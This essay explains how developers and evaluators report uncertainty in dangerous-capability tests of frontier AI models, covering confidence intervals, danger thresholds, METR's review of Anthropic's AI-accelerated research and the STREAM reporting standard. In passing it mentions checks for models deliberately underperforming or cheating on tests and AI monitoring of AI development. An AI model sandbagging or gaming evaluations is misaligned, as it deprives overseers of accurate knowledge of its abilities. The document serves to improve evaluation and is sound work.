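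"We cannot rule out" can similarly lose its meaning, because it is true of any model after a weak enough test. With ten runs, an evaluator can rule out a 30% success rate at 95% confidence only if every run fails. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, which would prevent the evaluator from ruling out the 30% rate. With 100 runs, any result up to 22 successes would rule out the 30% rate, and a model with a true rate of 10% would almost always pass. Readers therefore learn little about the model from "cannot rule out" after ten runs, but a lot after 100. They can tell the difference if the evaluator states in advance which results would rule out the danger and how likely a safe model is to produce them.

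### Delay and commercial interest

Caution also delays benefits, and the people who lose out may never know it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about failing to approve useful ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. An AI regulator could easily develop the same bias. Developers have a stronger reason to resist it, since they lose revenue when they hold back a model, but this may also lead them to underestimate the danger. Explicitly estimating the benefits lost to delay, and setting a date to review any restriction, would help counter both biases.

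Developers also have commercial reasons to report whichever figure suits them. A low figure helps a company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards, while a high one may impress investors and customers. A company can report the figure it prefers without falsifying anything, by choosing between the median and the best run after seeing both. In toxicology, Finkel noted that every recent re-evaluation proposed by the EPA would lower the official risk. He suggested elsewhere that this was partly because the EPA relied on industry for much of the new data on individual chemicals, and researchers could choose which studies to pursue and promote.

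Choosing the percentile before testing and using it for every model would remove most of this freedom. A developer that had committed to the 95th percentile and the uniform prior would have to report 36% after one success in ten runs, even if it preferred to publish the observed 10%. It could still influence the result by choosing easier or harder tasks or putting less effort into elicitation, so outside evaluators would need to check those choices as well.

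## Comparing the estimate with a danger threshold

After choosing which figure to report, a developer has to compare it with the capability threshold in its policy. The evidence can show that the model is above the threshold, show that it is below, or leave both possibilities open. If both remain open, the test has not ruled out the danger.

When the estimate comes with an interval, the model is above the threshold if the lower bound is above it, and below the threshold if the upper bound is below it. If the interval spans the threshold, the verdict is "not ruled out". Under the hypothetical policy with a 30% threshold, exact 95% intervals give these verdicts:

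| Successful runs | Lower bound | Measured rate | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% | 17% | Shown to be below |
| 2 of 10 | 3% | 20% | 56% | Not ruled out |
| 4 of 10 | 12% | 40% | 74% | Not ruled out |
| 14 of 20 | 46% | 70% | 88% | Shown to be above |

The developer's choice of figure changes the outcome only in the middle rows. Suppose the developer adds safeguards when its chosen figure reaches 30%. After 4 successes in 10, it would add them if it used the measured rate or the upper bound, but not if it used the lower bound. After 2 in 10, it would add them only if it used the upper bound.

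Suppose the danger threshold is a 30% success rate and a model succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts. The lower bound is below the threshold and the upper bound is above it, so the test hasn't shown the model to be on either side. The measured rate of 40% suggests that the model is probably above the threshold. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds 30% is 79%, compared with 31% after 2 successes in 10. "Not ruled out" describes both results, so a developer that publishes this verdict should also give the probability or the interval.

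### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof falls on whoever loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If a developer adds safeguards only after someone has shown that the model is above the threshold, the burden is on the people who want safeguards. If it omits them only after showing that the model is below the threshold, the burden is on the developer. Acting on the central estimate puts the burden on neither side, much like the balance-of-probabilities standard in civil courts.

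The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. After three successes in three runs, the lower bound is only 29%, so a developer that acts only on proof of danger could always stay under the 30% threshold by running each test no more than three times. If the developer instead had to show that a model was below the threshold, it would need at least 11 runs, because after ten straight failures the upper bound of the two-sided interval is still just above 30%. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards would then have a reason to test more.

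The two definite verdicts, above and below the threshold, also need different evidence. Claiming that a model is above requires showing that its successes were real and didn't come from leaked answers, cheating or faults in the test. Claiming that it is below requires showing that the testers gave it good tools and enough attempts, and checked for deliberate underperformance.

### How developers have decided

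When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported different conclusions for two thresholds. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the model was the first to trigger the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, after testers found that it might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic said it had "ruled out" that the model needed the stronger protections of the next level, ASL-4.

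The ASL-4 claim needed stronger evidence, and readers had little to check it against. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 thresholds, and the test results that would serve as warning signs, before training ASL-3 models. Obsolete found that the policy in force in May 2025 described the thresholds only in general terms and left out the detailed warning signs. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic was free to change its policy, but readers can't judge a claim that a model is below a threshold unless they know which results would have counted as crossing it.

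OpenAI has also acted before it had proof. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical cyber ability, and as more evidence came in, it rated the model Critical on 1 September. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, so some of the precautions came more than three weeks before the rating. In November, OpenAI published its conclusion that both GPT-6.2 models met its thresholds, which is a stronger verdict than being unable to rule this out.

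Anthropic's September decision on Claude Opus 5.5 is ambiguously worded. It treats the model as meeting the first chemical and biological threshold, for known weapons, which might mean that Anthropic thinks the model can help with such weapons, or only that Anthropic can't rule this out. It treats the model as not meeting the second threshold, for novel weapons, which might mean that even a cautious estimate is below the threshold, or only that the central estimate is.

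### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice requires a safety margin for missed ability, later improvements and evaded safeguards. The code does not set the size of the margin, so each developer has to choose one and justify it.

Adding a margin can change the verdict on the same test result. In the earlier example, a developer worries about a 30% success rate but acts at a measured 18%, in case better elicitation would double the odds. If the model completes 15 of 100 tasks, the interval is 9% to 24%. The whole interval is below 30% but includes 18%, so the margin changes the verdict from "shown to be below" to "not ruled out". The developer should publish both thresholds, because a reader who sees only the 18% may mistake it for the dangerous level and add another margin below it.

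### What counts as doubling the pace

The most detailed public argument about whether a developer has crossed a danger threshold concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research. This threshold is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans for increasingly capable models. It was motivated by the fear of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next one sooner and leaves people less time to check it.

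Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which the company's models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace.

To judge whether progress has doubled in pace, Anthropic compares it both with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to the research and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such a contribution. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress even more if it continues. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

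The words "plausible" and "expect" lower the standard of proof. Anthropic doesn't have to show that AI caused the doubling, or wait until the doubling has happened. But the wording sets no confidence level, so it's unclear how to treat an estimate just under 2 with an interval that extends well above 2.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its own staff how much AI helps them. In one of its system cards, heavy users estimated their speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, according to a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. A later survey put the figure at about 4 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by autumn 2026, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without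 AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The 12-times estimate came from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

If these answers measured the pace of progress, Anthropic would have passed the doubling threshold long ago. But the policy itself notes that doubling researchers' productivity is a different thing from doubling progress. Suppose that AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work of improving a model by a factor of $s$, and that the rest, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

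$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If AI speeds up half of the work by a factor of 4, progress is 1.6 times as fast. A factor of 12 raises this only to about 1.85, and no speed-up of that half can raise it above 2.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) calls surveys that rely on such judgments flawed but useful, because they are cheap to run and can address questions that are otherwise intractable. It considers the most serious flaw to be that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR's own survey has separate questions about speed and the value of the work. The two can differ, for example if people spend the time they save on tasks that were hardly worth doing.

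Sceptics therefore expected a much smaller real acceleration than the surveys suggested. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small and poorly framed, and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. In a small survey, how one answer is counted can matter as much as whether ten test runs produce one success or none.

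METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before being able to automate all of it. Much of the other evidence Anthropic relied on was unpublished. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration as examples.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. That evidence included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key area of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had the burden of showing that the risk was very low, and METR thought the report had not met it.

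### "Less than a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. It said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded 2.

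METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" covers both 1.97 and 1.1, but a reader would worry much more about 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

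METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed an "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

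In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not seen a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz notes that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. That lower bound alone can't show that the speed-up was below 2.

### METR's measurement

By then, METR had begun its own study at Anthropic, which it published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for just over 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

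The main published measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic calls its version AECI, after the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, the measurement is consistent with a doubling but doesn't establish one.

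METR gave two other ranges, which are easy to confuse with that interval. Its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the analysis, for example by changing the statistical method or leaving out certain models. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration on well-specified tasks were nearer 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz calls this range a confidence interval in a summary, but METR gave it no confidence level. The range is a judgement based on everything METR saw, including evidence it couldn't publish, and is wider than the statistical interval for the benchmark trend.

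The result depends partly on which models METR counted. It included three unreleased ones (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4), which finished training between July and October. Counting them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card for a Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9. Counting them also makes it much harder to argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could read the data that way.

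The philosopher Toby Ord still favours something like the single-jump reading. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks.

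The catching-up explanation matters for the threshold because Anthropic's policy also uses the fastest extended progress without AI as a baseline. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on the index before October 2025 and have gained 19 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9. If the company had once sustained 13 points a year without significant help from AI, the ratio to that faster baseline would be only about 1.5.

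Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the comparison with other companies against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong to expect so little speed-up. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. Tadepalli's check is more useful to outsiders because they can repeat it.

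All these figures describe tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can grade. METR says this could make it overestimate the acceleration if messier work has sped up less. It also lists reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. For example, AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, yet AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

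### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls the figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The following arithmetic is only an illustration and does not come from METR. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate is 0.9 above that rate. If AI caused 80% of the excess, AI alone would have raised the pace to

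$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7.$$

Applying the same share to the ends of the interval gives 1.4 to 2.4. This range is too narrow because it treats the 80% as exact. The central figure is further below 2 than METR's 1.9, but the upper end is still above 2.

However, Anthropic's policy requires the total pace to double, and AI plausibly has to account for a substantial part of the increase. The total of 1.9 is therefore the figure to compare with 2, and an 80% share of the increase would easily count as substantial. Comparing 1.7 with 2 applies a stricter test than the policy's, because it requires AI to double the pace by itself.

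The two tests differ less in practice than they may seem to. Suppose 1.9 is the median of a lognormal distribution whose 97.5th percentile is 2.8. The chance that the total pace has at least doubled is then about 40%, and the chance that AI alone has doubled it is about 20%. By the rule for yes-or-no decisions, a developer that thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm should act under either test.

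Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, said Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of their report and the company's policy. The published benchmark figures alone don't prove this, since 1.9 is just short of 2. Her view is easier to defend under the policy's wording, which counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

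### What Anthropic redacted

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day the study came out. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how the company stood against its policy.

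McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic had redacted the details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought this was the right choice but said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic kept the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

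McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but it applies more to the causes of the acceleration than to its size. Publishing a probability that the pace has doubled would help competitors little, and it would show readers how close METR and Anthropic think the company is to the threshold. METR could also put a probability on its judgement that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Readers would still have to trust METR, but they would know more precisely what it believed.

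### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in a document for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner recounts that the company revised its description of this risk twice in about two weeks. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

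The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated one day before that last filing. In it, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. A reader who saw only the system card could easily have thought that the company was still below the threshold.

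It makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research that produced them is over. An average can also hide a recent rise. If Anthropic's pace had climbed steadily from its old rate in October 2025, an average of 1.9 times that rate over the following year would imply a pace of 2.8 times the old rate by the end. The scores are too noisy to show whether this happened, but a developer that waited for the average to reach 2 might act months late.

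A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of the redactions. Without a date and a number, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the expectation was right.

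In the filing, Anthropic stated where it thought it stood relative to its policy. This was part of what McCandlish had promised, but the filing did not include the supporting analysis. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and their implications, and that further reports would follow. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

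For a company that has met this threshold, Anthropic's policy includes plans for stronger security, systematic checks on whether the company's models behave as intended, and a record of all critical AI development. AI would search that record for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. The policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

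Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted this delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

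A 14-day wait does little harm if Anthropic has overestimated the acceleration, so strong evidence isn't needed to justify it. Still, Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training within about three months of one another, and a 14-day wait after each would have taken up a sizeable part of the gap before the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have been longer than most of those gaps, and would need better evidence that the danger is real.

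## Writing the report and checking someone else's

Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold but gave no number or date that outsiders could check. A useful evaluation report lets readers follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the conclusion and find any step they dispute.

To check a report, readers need to know what harm the evaluator had in mind, who would cause it and how many attempts that person could make. They need the statistic, the token budget, the number of tasks and runs, and the interval's confidence level and method. The evaluator should also describe the elicitation work, give a reason for leaving out any run, and list the known errors that make the result too high or too low. Readers also need the threshold, the decision rule, the date when the evaluator fixed both, and the results that would have led to a different verdict.

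### One result, reported twice

Suppose that a model tries 30 hacking tasks once each and completes two. Its success rate is 6.7%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.8% to 22%. Under the hypothetical policy with a 30% threshold, the developer could write:

> We tested whether the model could break into a small company's network for a criminal who gets only one attempt. It tried 30 different tasks once each, with its refusals switched off and up to 50 million tokens per task, and completed two. Our central estimate is a mean success rate of 6.7%. The exact two-sided 95% interval, which allows only for chance, is 0.8% to 22%. Two engineers spent 80 hours improving the prompts and tools. On our previous model, another 200 hours doubled the odds of success. The same gain here would raise the estimate to 12.5% and the upper end to 36%. We reran one task after a server crash and left out no other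 runs. The networks had no defenders, which makes our figures too high, but real attackers may spend more tokens, which would make them too low. Our danger threshold is a 30% success rate. A week before testing, we registered our decision rule with an outside institute. The model is below the threshold if the upper end stays under 30% after we double the odds, and above it if the unadjusted lower end is over 30%. Our verdict is "not ruled out". One success or none would have put the model below the threshold, and 15 or more above it.

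A reader who thinks the allowance for missed ability is too generous can remove it, which lowers the upper end to 22% and changes the verdict to "below". The reader can also work out that the test was too small. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have only a 55% chance of getting at most one success in 30 tasks. With 100 tasks, the same rule would clear that model about 99% of the time.

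A developer could describe the same test very differently:

> In extensive testing, the model failed at hacking in the typical run. Its success rate was conservatively 6.7%, down from 20% for our previous model and far below our danger threshold of 40%. We have therefore ruled out dangerous hacking ability.

| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "extensive testing" | Gives no number of tasks or runs. Both 2 in 30 and 20 in 300 are 6.7%, but the upper ends are 22% and 10%. |
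| "failed … in the typical run" | Would be true of any model that succeeds less than half the time. |
| "conservatively 6.7%" | Gives no direction. The figure is the plain average, with no allowance for anything. |
| "down from 20%" | The 20% was for success within five attempts. If the tasks were equally hard, the old model's single-attempt rate was about 4%, so the rate may have risen. |
| "threshold of 40%" | The developer raised the threshold from 30% after seeing that the adjusted upper end was 36%. |
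| "ruled out" | Contradicts the rule that the developer had lodged before the test. |

### What the reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) sets out the most detailed standard for such reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not trials with human participants. For each of its 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for also meeting the further requirements. The information has to be in the developer's own report, even if the test's designers have already published it.

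These are the criteria that bear most directly on uncertainty:

| Subject | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Which scores would do so, why, and whether the evaluator set them before the test |
| Size of the test | Number of questions or tasks | If the evaluator used only some of them, the total and how it chose |
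| Grading of open answers | Whether human graders agreed, or whether anyone checked the automated grader | A statistic for the level of agreement |
| Model version | Whether it was the released version, and which safeguards were on | If it was a different version, an estimate of the difference in ability |
| Elicitation | Prompts, sampling method, tools and scaffolding | Details of each, with limits on time and tokens |
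| Result | The most suitable statistics, such as the mean and the maximum | Why the evaluator chose them |
| Statistical uncertainty | An interval with its confidence level, or another suitable measure | Number of runs |
| Other test conditions | Results with, for example, different tools or safeguards, or a statement that nobody tested this | Statistics for each condition, or a reason for not testing |
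| Human comparison | People's scores, or a reason for having none | Uncertainty in those scores, and any differences between the two tests |
| Conclusion | What evidence would have changed it significantly | Whether the developer recorded this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |
| Forecast | How better tools might improve the model over 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 for open weights | Reasons, and a tentative prediction of when a model in the family will reach a threshold |
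| Disagreement | Whether staff had notable doubts or disputes | What they were and how the developer dealt with them |

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases. They also give an invented example for each criterion. In one, undergraduates in science and engineering score 60% on a test, and a model scoring below that would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that ability, and more tests would be needed. This is sensible for an easy multiple-choice test, where failure is more informative than success.

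Another example shows how a report can state what would have changed its verdict. The imaginary developer tells the British and American institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Such a rule is easy to check but can be badly designed. Under this one, a model that raised novices' success rate by 80 percentage points but met no other condition would keep its lower rating.

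The standard measures how well a developer reports a test rather than how good the test is. In one of its own examples, an imaginary model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a questionable 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That width matches the stated standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs, so the interval seems to leave out uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the test had 48 questions with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, including that uncertainty would widen the interval to about 38% to 57%. The standard also has no criterion for runs that the evaluator left out, such as GPT-6 Astra's interrupted attempt at Zero Energy.

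The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that developers reporting biological tests publish one example question, omitting hazardous details such as the name of a virus if necessary, and describe their methods in full when they use a public benchmark. If people took part, the report should state how much biology they knew and how experienced they were with the AI system. The Forum's guidance on capability assessments also recommends repeating tests with varied prompts and checking whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance.

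### What readers found in published reports

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (June 2025) reviewed eight AI developers' biological tests. They found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic gave the most detail, but some of it was hard to interpret. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. That would be a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not said what the maximum was.

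Developers have a good reason to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon. But Ho and Berg point out that the range of possible scores, the elicitation methods and the identity of the testers are unlikely to be dangerous to publish. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. A decision can be right even if the developer explains it poorly, but outsiders then have to work out the justification themselves.

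Other critics made similar complaints in 2025. OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats, but didn't say which results would show that they could. Its o3 model had already matched or beaten experts on three of four biology tests. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

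In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. These three reports were among the most detailed of that spring. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and saying what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

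No single test came close to meeting every criterion. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. The researchers had all helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying. To limit bias, two of them independently scored most of the tests, and they invited the companies to object.

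Some omissions changed what the results seemed to show. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison on the virology test was unfair to the experts, because they had taken a harder version.

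OpenAI used the easier version too, and reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1, which looked like no progress. The test's designers later ran both models on the harder version, in which a model must pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and the designers hadn't yet published their recommendation, so it wasn't concealing anything. But a reader could easily have mistaken the easier test's ceiling for the limit of the model's ability.

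All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores can't show whether the standard has changed anything. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. EvalEval, a project that catalogues published AI test scores, finds complete documentation of the setup for only about 3% of them. Its collection covers AI tests in general, and reporting may be better for dangerous capabilities.

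The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model predicts the results of biology experiments. OpenAI says it used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so readers can tell that the sample is small and that some results may be related. For another test, in which the model ran a simulated laboratory, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet have a threshold for concern. That admission is candid, but without a threshold, no score on the test would have automatically raised an alarm.

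Developers have also started to correct reports openly. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records revisions made six days after publication. One adds that seeing no failures in alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that a verdict is wrong, but each is a reason to ask for more information before relying on it.

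- **A percentage with no run count.** Readers can sometimes work out a minimum. A rate of 6.7% needs at least 15 runs, and 1 success in 15 has an upper end of 32%.
- **A different statistic or test format for the newest model.** The developer should give both models' results on the same basis.
- **"Conservative" or "bound" with no explanation.** In OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, the company says it tests models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This describes a setting, and the resulting score can still be too low because of chance or poor tools. In its o3 report, OpenAI had called evaluations "a lower bound for potential capabilities".
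- **A threshold that moved after the result.** There may be a good reason, such as the discovery that a test was faulty, but the developer should publish both thresholds and the verdict under each.
- **Comparison only with the developer's previous model.** Suppose each model scores 4 points higher than the last, which is too little for a 100-task test to detect. After five releases, the score will have risen by 20 points without any single comparison showing a significant change.
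- **A low score with no count of refusals.** The model may have declined to answer questions it could have answered.
- **Excluded runs that all point the same way.** An example is discarding suspicious successes but keeping suspicious failures.
- **No result that would have changed the verdict.** In that case, the test did not contribute to the decision.

Revised thresholds are hard to spot if the developer keeps no record of changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. They found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that without a change log outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it relied on words such as "severe" that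 nobody can measure. A company can change what such words mean in practice without editing its policy.

### Checking forecasts afterwards

Suppose a developer publishes 95% upper bounds for 20 models, meant to allow for ability its tests missed, and outside teams later retest all of them with better tools. If the bounds are sound, about one model should exceed its bound. Two or more would do so 26% of the time, so two would be weak evidence against the bounds. Four would suggest that the bounds were too low, since four or more models would exceed sound bounds only 1.6% of the time.

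This check needs many models. With five, there is a 23% chance that at least one exceeds its bound even if the method is sound. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but one flaw in the developer's software could affect all 20 models. The outside teams should retest every model or a random selection, because retesting only the suspicious ones would make the developer look worse than it is.

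Forecasts of specific events are easier to check. A forecast such as "a 40% chance that a team with 500 hours could get this model above 30%" also needs a date and someone to judge the result. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a forecast that predicts a gain of about 1.3 times on most tasks within three to four months. It has a date but no probability or named test.

One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the event's true chance is $q$, the expected score is

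$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. An evaluator who believes the chance is 10% but reports 30% to be cautious would expect a score of 0.13 instead of 0.09. Forecasters who know that someone will score them therefore have a reason to state what they believe. The developer can still be cautious by choosing to act on a 10% chance.

When evaluators correct a report, they should keep the original forecast so that readers can still score it. SecureBio, which designed the virology test that OpenAI used for o3, publishes errata when it finds mistakes and when it changes its opinion.

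### What to disclose when evidence is secret

When a developer has good reason to withhold details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. The developer should say what kind of evidence it removed, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it, as METR was able to do for its study of Anthropic.

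The statement also needs to include what the outside body could see and do, and how long it had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, while others can examine its internal workings or retrain it. An independent institute's finding of "no concerns" means much less after three days of questions than after a month with full access.

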